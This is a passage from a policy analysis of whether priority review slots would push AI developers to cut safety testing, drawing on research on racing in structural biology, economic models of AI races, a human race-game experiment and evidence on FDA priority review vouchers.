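A higher penalty for defects makes the product safer but does not cancel the effect of the slot. Doubling L halves the defect chance with and without the slot, but the slot still raises that chance by half and removes 1.6 months of testing. If the slot's only benefit is time, its value is c multiplied by the months it saves, and the proportional rise in risk is h multiplied by those months. Here the rise is 0.125 × 4, or 50 percent, and it would be the same if a month were worth considerably more than $2 million, as long as the developer still did some testing.

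The figure for h fits Hill and Stein's assumptions about rivals. It applies to a developer that is sure it has one competitor, which is equally likely to have started at any time up to four months before or after it. If that competitor reasons the same way, both test for 4.8 months and each still has an even chance of the slot. Each would be about $0.8 million better off if both tested for 6.4 months, but either would do worse by testing longer alone.

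This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the developer can file sooner only by testing less, not by hiring more people. The second is that L includes only the developer's own losses. If patients bear part of the harm, a developer with no rivals will also test too little, so its 8 percent risk is a baseline for measuring the effect of the race, not a safe level.

### A test on protein structures

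Hill and Stein tested their theory in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, they deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive makes an unusually good test because it records when teams did their work and scores how well they did it. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the archive, using four measures:

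- Potential is the number of citations, as a rank, that a structure could expect from what scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein, its organism and how many papers already discussed it.
- Competition is whether a second team had deposited its own version before the first team's structure became public.
- Quality combines the sharpness of the experimental data, how well the model of the protein fits those data, and how many of its chemical bonds have implausible angles.
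- Working time runs from the collection of the X-ray data to the deposit of the structure.

The working-time measure is the weakest because it leaves out the months teams spend growing protein crystals. The quality scores are much harder to dispute because the archive calculates or checks them itself, so a team can't make a poor structure look good.

Among ordinary university and industry laboratories, the results matched the theory's predictions. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, from a base of about 6 percent. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. About 35 percent of all structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of the sharpness that drug designers need.

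Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the quality gap between more and less promising proteins. When Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the molecule, which is a good guide to difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. Quality also fell as potential rose among projects led by the same scientist, so the result does not come only from careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins. In that comparison, however, the difference in working time was no longer statistically significant.

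The more persuasive comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They have less reason to care about priority, and they published only 19 percent of their structures in journals, against 83 percent for other laboratories. Quality fell less steeply in these groups, though it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty explained the pattern. They also spent more time on promising structures, while other laboratories spent less. After subtracting the groups' pattern from that of the other laboratories, Hill and Stein estimate that competition sped up work by over four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this a cautious estimate because the public groups may have felt some competition too.

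These groups also show why short working times are poor evidence of cut corners. However promising the protein, they finished sooner than the other laboratories, by more than a year on average, largely because they seldom wrote a paper about the structure. Their structures were about as good as the other laboratories' for obscure proteins and better for promising ones.

Competition was not randomly assigned in either comparison, so Hill and Stein added a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some were told that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. The survey then listed six kinds of care, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing computer code. Expecting a rival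 lowered the scores for these by 3.4 percent on average, and by 5 to 10 percent for repeating experiments or adding new ones.

The scientists planned to cut a third of their time but only a small part of their checks, a difference that matters for fast lanes. They might save most of that time by working longer hours or putting other projects aside. They might also do the same checks less thoroughly, which a list of yes, maybe and no answers would miss. People may be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check. More than 8,000 scientists in structural biology and other fields also took the survey. Expected competition shortened the planned time in every field and lowered the score for care in nearly all of them, but fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied.

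Later teams repaired much of the damage by solving the same proteins again. Their best versions closed about 75 percent of the gap between the rushed structures and the quality Hill and Stein would have expected without racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming about $120,000 a structure, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if the cost per structure varies. The upper figures count every repeated structure, including those no better than the original, so the lower figures are a safer guide to the cost of racing. The totals also don't subtract any benefit from having a rough structure sooner.

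### What it costs to come second

The pressure to hurry depends on how much second place is worth. Hill and Stein (2025) measured this in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using 1,611 races in which two or more teams had independently finished the same structure before any of them published it. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a leading journal. They still received about 44 percent of the citations that a pair of papers earned together, whereas the loser in Loury's model gets nothing.

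Scientists expected much worse. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents thought, on average, that a beaten paper would lose 59 percent of its citations. They also put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 percent, but the actual rate in the archive was about 3 percent.

In Hill and Stein's model, if a rival is certain to be in the race, the pressure to stop early is proportional to the gap between the winner's and the loser's shares of the credit. The measured gap is 12 percentage points, whereas it would be 100 if the winner took all the credit. The 59 percent loss that scientists fear would imply a gap of about 42 points, so scientists who act on that fear would feel about three and a half times as much pressure as the measured gap justifies.

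Developers could make the same mistake about priority slots. For example, McDermott spoke of a race when TEMPO launched, but that looked premature months later. If a regulator never says how many slots remain, developers may rush more than a slot is worth.

Losing can also lead to better work. The teams in the main comparison had already finished, so they could change little. Other teams had run their first experiments but had not yet deposited anything when they learned that a rival had beaten them. They took 1.4 years longer than the teams that had already finished, and tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, which helped offset the lost credit. A developer that misses a slot might similarly spend the extra months testing, since it no longer has a place to lose.

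### How far a regulated filing resembles science

Hill and Stein's results should apply best where companies agree on which products are valuable, finishing second brings a smaller reward, and extra time reliably improves the work. The first two conditions probably hold for a scarce slot in a large market. The third holds for some kinds of testing, such as patient follow-up, where three more months will reveal slow-acting problems, but it may not hold for running the same benchmark for longer.

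A developer whose product injures people may lose the product, which is a heavier penalty than losing some credit, as a scientist does for publishing a blurred structure. In the worked example, the heavier penalty lowers the risk at every deadline but does not remove the incentive to win the slot.

Some rushed work is also easy to repair. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who surveyed proteins from over 700 species of bird. If Sibley had published a year early with half the species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But redoing a rushed protein structure usually takes a new crystal and a new experiment. AI products can have either kind of problem. A developer can correct a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but if it left older scanners out of a trial, it has to go back to the hospitals. Hill and Stein mention a medical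 case of the harder kind, AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which some participants accidentally got half doses. They think extreme time pressure probably caused the mistake, and correcting the study would have required new participants.

The largest difference is that a regulator can refuse permission, demand more data and keep the product off the market until it gets them. Journals have reviewers too, but Hill and Stein found much the same link between potential and poor quality among papers in the same journal, so peer review did not remove it.

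Even so, a reviewer may protect the public less than the share of defects it catches suggests. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example catches half of the remaining defects. When it catches one, the developer keeps its slot but is delayed by ten months, which costs it $20 million. A defect then costs the developer $60 million on average instead of $100 million, because half the time the reviewer finds it before any user does. With the slot on offer, the developer therefore files after only 2.8 months, with a 20 percent chance of a defect. The reviewer catches half of these defects, so the chance that one reaches the public is 10 percent, compared with 12 percent without a reviewer.

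The result changes if rejection is expensive. Acorn's rejection meant three more years and a $30 million trial. If delay costs $2 million a month, a similar rejection would cost the developer in the example about $100 million, as much as a defect that reached users. The developer would then test for the full 4.8 months, and the reviewer would cut the public's risk from 12 percent to about 6 percent. The threat of rejection works only for defects that the reviewer has some chance of finding.

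## What do models and experiments on AI races show?

Models of AI races add the risk of an accident to models of patent races. A developer that skimps on safety may finish first, but its system is more likely to cause a disaster that destroys the prize. Most of these models concern a race to build AI powerful enough to at least dominate a market, a far larger prize than a review slot that saves a few months.

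### The original model

The idea goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published as a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

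A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

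s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if µ is at least as large as en. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they mind losing more, and when skill counts for less compared with risk-taking.

Knowledge of progress makes the race more dangerous. For µ = 2, the formulas in the report give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
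|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second-strongest team. If that lead is small, the strongest team has to give up most of its precautions to stay ahead. This matches the finding from patent races that competition is fiercest when rivals are close.

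More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

### More companies sharing the same resources

Teams in this model can go faster only by being less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each company a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. When more companies split the industry's fixed resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe.

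Once the market passes a critical size, companies keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning could lead a company to support regulation that slows everyone down.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers risk when the number of competitors is below the critical size and raises risk when it is above. With few competitors, a company may spend the extra money on both speed and safety. Similarly, a well-funded developer that wants a priority slot may be able to file early without dropping a trial.

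### How much of the race comes from the prize?

AI companies have two reasons to move faster than would be best for them as a group. Each wants to beat the others, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two reasons.

The model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start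 raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent.

Gan then asks how large a cut in danger would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule that binds every lab, a cut of 0.25 percent is enough, because that is the monthly cost of waiting for profits. If the labs choose separately but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize, each needs a cut of 0.75 percent, because it bears only a third of the danger it adds. Once speed helps to win the prize, the requirement becomes

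Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

In the model, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ is the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Racing labs in the model refuse delays that would make all of them better off.

| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
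| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab bears all the danger it adds | about 37 months | 33% |
| Separate choices, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each lab bear all the danger it adds, removing the prize closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two estimates is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize as a lab that bears all of it.

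These figures describe a scenario, not estimates of what real labs will do. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to make that their best choice. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average. If κ is halved, the race takes 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. The 69-month figure describes a near halt, since the labs would spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research.

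Gan applied the model to the White House Accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Suppose the audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5. Speed would then be less dangerous, so racing labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the same safety spending under a common rule would cut it to 4 percent. The labs would keep racing because the audits don't change the value of a month's lead. Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits work or include an auditor who can stop a release.

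Restraint by a single lab also helps less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise found that rivals slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution.

### When can rivals hold back on their own?

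In Gan's model, labs choose their speed once and can't respond to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than capability grows at the companies' top speed. Once the leading company's capability passes the threshold, both companies face a disaster that would end their profits for good.

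The companies can race at top speed forever, or they can pace themselves. When pacing, tied companies advance along the threshold together. If one is ahead, it goes no more than a chosen distance beyond the threshold, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither company would gain by abandoning it alone. Of the two patterns, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

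Suppose, using invented numbers, that both companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year when they race and that safety research advances at half their top speed. Pacing would then lower their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. If they are tied at the threshold, pacing is better for the pair only if racing carries the equivalent of at least a 5 percent yearly risk of disaster. Each company is also tempted to race alone, because it could then take profits from its rival.

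This temptation is stronger when companies can hide their capabilities. AI companies often have more capable models internally than they have released. If a rival sees a new capability only after a delay, a company that exceeds the common pace can build up a lead before the rival responds. A longer delay allows a larger lead and makes the common pace harder to sustain.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines companies that can't restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop even if its rival stayed at the same level. A company at that point can stop safely because its rival will see this and stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each strongly suspects that the other will never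 stop.

Better monitoring doesn't always help. When companies trust each other moderately, somewhat faster detection can encourage each to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, instead of stopping first. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is even faster.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly found that it helps. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond when a rival slows down. If a regulator published a list of developers preparing to apply for a priority slot, the developers would learn how close the race was but not whether their rivals were shortening their tests. The list could therefore make developers hurry without helping them slow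 down together.

### An experiment with human players

People may not follow any of these equations. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play a race online. The players competed in pairs, each running a company that chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round:

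- If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit.
- If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2.
- If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The leader won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

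Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent maximum, but people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often people chose Unsafe, but they found no such link.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. People in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, but the comparison is weak because they took part later than the others and 69 percent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the analysis that adjusted for nationality, age and sex.

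A higher maximum risk may have had so little effect because the rules give a large prize for even a tiny lead. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum risk, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who does the same shares the prize and earns 59 units. If the player chooses Unsafe once, they win the whole prize but run a 10 percent risk of losing everything, which raises their expected earnings to about 99 units. The rival then has a reason to choose Unsafe twice.

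Fernández Domingos and Han's main findings came from unplanned, exploratory analyses. The strongest was that players seemed to copy each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Some of this link may reflect pairs in which both players liked taking risks. In the preregistered analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, the link was less than half as strong as in the comparable exploratory model and narrowly missed statistical significance.

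The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

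Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased unsafe play. Hill and Stein's survey of scientists varied whether there was a rival, but it measured intentions rather than choices with money at stake. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the race game with frontier language models and found that the models followed more extreme strategies than people, so they may be poor substitutes for human players.

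### When speed rewards safe behaviour

Speed can also be a reward for being careful. The relevant model builds on *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models developers that copy whichever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. In a short race for a large prize, developers as a group do better by being unsafe if (1 − p)s is greater than 1. For example, if unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast, the group does better by being unsafe when the risk of losing everything is below about 33 percent.

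With the same speed advantage, unsafe behaviour remains the more successful strategy well beyond that point, until the risk reaches 78 percent, because unsafe developers always beat safe ones to the prize. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but competition favours unsafe behaviour. Below 33 percent, safety rules would make developers worse off, although this calculation excludes harm to customers and the public.

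In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) then let safe developers reward or punish others. A safe developer could speed up another safe one, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, or slow down an unsafe one, for example by reporting misconduct. Either action also slowed the developer that took it.

In some conditions, rewards made development both faster and safer. Developers that reward others gain ground against unsafe ones when

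p > 1 − (1 + boost − cost) / (3s)

When one developer helps another, the helper loses some speed and the helped developer gains some. In one of the paper's examples, where s is 1.5, the helper loses 1.5 and the helped developer gains 3. The risk needed to favour safe behaviour then falls from 78 to 44 percent. Safe developers that help one another also move faster than they would alone.

Rewarding safe developers with help works only if the help is worth much more to the recipient than it costs the giver. Otherwise, punishment reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well. Rewards also had a free-rider problem, since safe developers that accepted help without giving any did better than the helpers. When the risk was low, however, punishment could suppress fast development that would have benefited the group, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown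 and punishment when it is clearly high.

A regulator could avoid the free-rider problem because it doesn't compete with the developers it helps. But giving a slot to the first developer to file would not reproduce the model's result. There, a developer gains speed only after another developer has seen it behave safely. A first-come slot rewards early filing, whether the developer finished its tests quickly or skipped some.

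### From market leadership to a review slot

A slot worth a few months is a small prize by the standards of these models. In the previous section's example, the slot was worth $8 million and a defect cost $100 million. In Armstrong's terms, losing the slot is about 8 percent as bad as a disaster, so e is roughly 0.08. At that value, two developers would choose complete safety whenever µ was at least 0.16. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries developing superintelligence, also makes the size of the winner's advantage central, and argues that self-interest could lead both countries to accept a moratorium.

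Yet the same slot raised the chance of a defect by half in the worked example. The models give different results because Armstrong's teams can reach complete safety by sacrificing only speed in the race. The developer in the worked example stops testing while some risk remains, so even a small reward for filing sooner makes it stop earlier.

A slot may also be worth more than the sales it brings forward, because an early start can help a company lead its market. With Gan's value for κ, a four-month head start would raise one lab's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33 to 40 percent in a race among three otherwise equal labs. If leading the market is worth billions, that increase could be worth far more than four months of sales. But Gan chose κ to fit a scenario, and nobody has measured how much a faster review improves a developer's chance of leading an AI market. The effect is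 likely to be larger where customers rarely switch products, as with software that hospitals build into their daily work.

In a race for a slot, an unsafe AI system usually doesn't ruin rival developers. If it misses strokes, for example, it harms patients and its own developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back because a disaster would ruin both of them, a reason that developers competing for a slot mostly lack. These developers also file only once, so one that learns its rival skipped tests may find out too late to respond. Voluntary restraint therefore looks less likely in a race for a slot than in a race towards dangerous AI, even though the smaller prize gives developers less reason to rush.

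None of the models by Armstrong, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh includes a regulator that can refuse permission. The models by Han and colleagues come closest, because unsafe developers may be caught in any round and lose that round's income. In a short race this barely changes the outcome, because a developer that is caught can still win the final prize. A reviewer that sends back a weak application but keeps the developer's place in the queue would create much the same incentive. Taking the place away would be a stronger deterrent, because the developer would lose the reward it had hurried to win.

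## What have priority review vouchers done?

US drug regulation offers a long-running test of whether companies change their behaviour to get a faster review. Since 2007, companies have been able to earn a priority review voucher by winning approval for a drug against certain neglected diseases. The voucher cuts the FDA's target for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. In 2025 the FDA launched a separate pilot, the national priority voucher, which promised a decision within one to two months on drugs officials selected.

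### How a company earns and uses a voucher

The academics David Ridley, Henry Grabowski and Jeff Moe proposed the priority review voucher in 2006. Companies had little reason to develop drugs for diseases such as malaria and river blindness, because most patients are poor. Congress adopted the idea for tropical diseases in 2007, then extended it to rare childhood diseases in 2012 and to treatments for threats such as anthrax and nerve agents in 2016.

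Each voucher involves two drugs. A company earns the voucher when the FDA approves the first, which must treat an eligible disease, contain an active ingredient the FDA has not approved before, and be enough of an advance to qualify for a six-month review itself. The voucher then shortens the review of a second drug, for any disease, from ten months to six. The company can use the voucher itself or sell it. *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that companies had sold 17 of the first 31 vouchers by September 2019.

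Every drug that meets the criteria earns a voucher, so filing sooner does little to raise a company's chance of getting one. Vouchers also don't expire, so an owner can wait to use one until another drug is ready. These vouchers can show whether companies care about review speed, but not whether competing for a few priority slots would make them test less.

Drug developers still race one another to some extent. Ridley (2017) points out in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* that once one drug for a disease reaches the market, the next is less likely to qualify for a voucher, because it has to improve on the first. But GAO counted five diseases, including malaria and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which two different drugs had each earned a voucher.

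Three companies also told GAO that they might redeem a voucher to get a drug to market before a competitor's. In principle, a voucher could even allow more testing, since a company could extend a trial by the four months it saves and still launch on the same day.

### What four months are worth

Companies can resell their vouchers, and the prices show how much buyers will pay for faster review. GAO found that vouchers sold for as little as $67.5 million in 2014 and as much as $350 million in 2015, then settled between $80 million and $130 million from 2017. Prices have since risen. Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell, for $190 million, a voucher that the FDA granted in September 2026, and RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* describes a similar sale.

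At $190 million, a voucher costs the buyer about $48 million for each month saved. The invented developer in the worked example valued a month at $2 million. Voucher buyers tend to own exceptionally profitable drugs, so an ordinary product would gain much less. Gilead bought two vouchers for $125 million and $290 million and used them on the HIV drugs Odefsey and Biktarvy. *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (Gosnell, Hu and colleagues, 2023) puts four months of the two drugs' 2022 sales at $500 million and $3.5 billion. Those figures explain why Gilead was willing to pay, but they overstate its gain because they are revenue, not profit, and come from a year when both drugs were well established.

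A voucher speeds up the FDA's decision but does not guarantee approval. Novartis used the first voucher awarded on an application for its drug canakinumab, and the FDA rejected the application.

### Did companies develop more drugs?

GAO found three studies that drew conclusions about whether vouchers affected drug development, one for each programme:

- For tropical diseases, a 2017 study found no increase in the number of new drugs entering trials.
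- For rare childhood diseases, a 2019 study found no increase in the number of drugs starting or completing trials, although eligible drugs moved through the trials faster than drugs for rare adult diseases.
- For threats such as anthrax, a 2018 study found that 25 of 26 products in trials already had public support, which left the voucher little to add.

All three studies share a co-author, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, whom Gosnell and colleagues describe as a lead critic of vouchers. The studies' results are therefore less independent of one another than they look, though that doesn't make them wrong.

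However, all seven companies GAO consulted said vouchers were a factor in their decisions about developing drugs, and one called them pivotal. These companies had all earned, bought or used a voucher, so they had an interest in the programme continuing. Their answers are also compatible with a small effect, since a company can count a voucher in a drug's favour even if it would have developed the drug anyway.

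There is some contrary evidence. *FDA Researchers Find PRV Program Stimulates Tropical Disease R&D* (Brennan, 2018) describes a study by three FDA researchers that found a significant increase in tropical drug development after the 2007 law. The increase was concentrated in malaria and tuberculosis, which also attract money from governments and charities, so a simple comparison of the years before and after the law can't separate the voucher's effect from other causes.

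Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development*, tried to separate them with a triple-difference design. They counted 13,803 later-stage trials that began between 2005 and 2019 and made three comparisons at once:

1. the years before and after a disease became eligible for a voucher;
2. eligible diseases and four that were never eligible, namely heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke;
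3. the US trial registry, which a company has to use if it wants a voucher, and registries in other countries.

If vouchers worked, trials of eligible diseases should have risen more in the US registry than elsewhere, after allowing for the trend in the other four diseases. The estimated effect was 0.41 with a standard error of 0.40, so chance could easily explain it (p = 0.31). Aerts and colleagues also looked for an effect that appeared only after several years and found none. Three of the p-values they print for those later years are above 1, which is impossible, but the estimates are smaller than their standard errors, so they would not be significant anyway.

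Aerts and colleagues conclude that the voucher had no impact on trial numbers. But their data fit a modest increase about as well as no increase, and for most of the diseases they had only two years of data from before the law. Gosnell and colleagues reviewed four studies and concluded more cautiously that a large and consistent effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

### Rewards for old drugs

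Companies did respond to the voucher when doing so cost them little. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) traced all 14 products that earned a tropical-disease voucher up to 2024. Before the FDA approved them, about half were already in use in a country where the disease is common. The median gap between first approval or use in such a country and FDA approval was 8.7 years according to the paper's abstract, but 9.7 years according to its results section.

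Some of the gaps between a drug's first launch and its FDA approval were far longer. Roche launched benznidazole, a treatment for Chagas disease, in 1971, and the FDA approved it in 2017. India approved miltefosine, a drug for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, in 2002. Paladin Labs bought the drug for $8.5 million in 2008, and its successor, Knight Therapeutics, assembled existing studies for the FDA and sold the resulting voucher for $125 million. There are also better examples, such as bedaquiline, a new tuberculosis drug that earned a voucher in 2012 and has since reached patients in more than 150 countries.

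For these older drugs, the voucher rewarded a company for filing paperwork, which is much easier than starting a new research programme. Developing a drug takes over a decade and costs billions of dollars on industry estimates, so a voucher worth $100 million may not persuade a company to start. A priority slot would require even less of an AI developer, which already has a product and only has to file it a few months sooner. The weak effect of vouchers on which drugs companies develop is therefore little reason to think that priority slots wouldn't affect when AI developers file.

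### Did vouchers make testing worse?

The closest evidence on how vouchers affect developers comes from drugs for rare childhood diseases. After Congress created a voucher for them, eligible drugs took less time to reach the next stage than drugs for rare adult diseases, in all three phases of human trials. Companies could have produced this pattern by cutting corners, but also by hiring more staff or giving a newly valuable drug priority over their other projects. The study measured how fast the drugs moved, not how many patients the trials enrolled or how long doctors followed them.

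No published study appears to have measured whether vouchers changed the quality of trials or the safety of the resulting drugs. Sanofi's dengue vaccine Dengvaxia, which earned a voucher, ran into serious safety controversies. These arose from its use in other countries before the FDA approved it in 2019, so they are poor evidence about the effects of an American incentive.

The childhood-disease programme's expiry dates would be a good place to look for rushed filings, because they put a deadline on an open-ended reward. Under the rule that applied in 2020, according to GAO, the FDA could award a voucher after 30 September 2020 only if it had recognised the drug as a candidate for a rare childhood disease by that date and approved it by 30 September 2022. Congress later moved both dates. By 2025 the last possible date for an award was 30 September 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Can the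 Tropical PRV Have Its Moment Again* (2025). The tropical-disease programme has never had an end date, so it could serve as a comparison.

A company that expected to miss such a date by a few weeks stood to lose $100 million or more, so it had a strong reason to file sooner. But the deadline applied to approval, so a weak application that the FDA sent back would miss it anyway. Congress had also renewed the programme before, so the company could hope for another extension. None of the studies of vouchers compares applications from just before a deadline with others, so we don't know whether the deadlines made companies file sooner. The timing can be close. Egetis received its voucher on 28 September 2026, two days before the old final date, although that date no longer mattered by then.

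Congress revived the programme in February 2026 and extended it to 30 September 2029. FDA Law Blog's *Rare Disease Month Developments Part 1* (2026) explains that the new law replaces the two dates with one. Under the old rule, a company that had its drug recognised by the first date got roughly two more years to win approval. Now every company has the same deadline for approval. With a six-month review, a company has to file by about March 2029, so the months before then could provide the missing evidence. Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* notes that the law also requires GAO to study the programme's effectiveness again.

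### The cost to other reviews

Vouchers also put pressure on the FDA, because reviewers have to hurry a drug they don't consider urgent. The agency told GAO that the childhood-disease programme had placed a substantial strain on its workload. A company using a voucher gives only 90 days' notice, which may be too little time for the agency to free the right specialists. Companies using a tropical-disease voucher had to give a year's notice until 2014, when Congress shortened the period because the wait made vouchers less useful, according to Aerts and colleagues.

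The extra fee, about $2.5 million per voucher in 2019, should pay for extra reviewers. The FDA had collected almost $44 million for the first 16 vouchers. But the agency can't predict whether the next voucher will be used for a diabetes drug or an arthritis drug, so it can't hire the right expert in advance. Ridley thinks a steady flow of vouchers would solve much of this problem. Four a year would bring in about $11 million, enough for around 22 new reviewers, if Congress also let the FDA pay them more.

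The harm in this part of the reviewer channel is easy to overlook because it can fall on a product with no connection to the fast lane. If a specialist spends the spring on a voucher drug, another company's application gets less attention or waits longer. Vouchers accounted for less than 1 percent of the FDA's reviews each year from 2011 to 2018. The FDA doesn't track the staff time they take, and nobody has measured whether other reviews suffered. An AI regulator with only a handful of specialists would have much less spare capacity.

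### The national priority voucher

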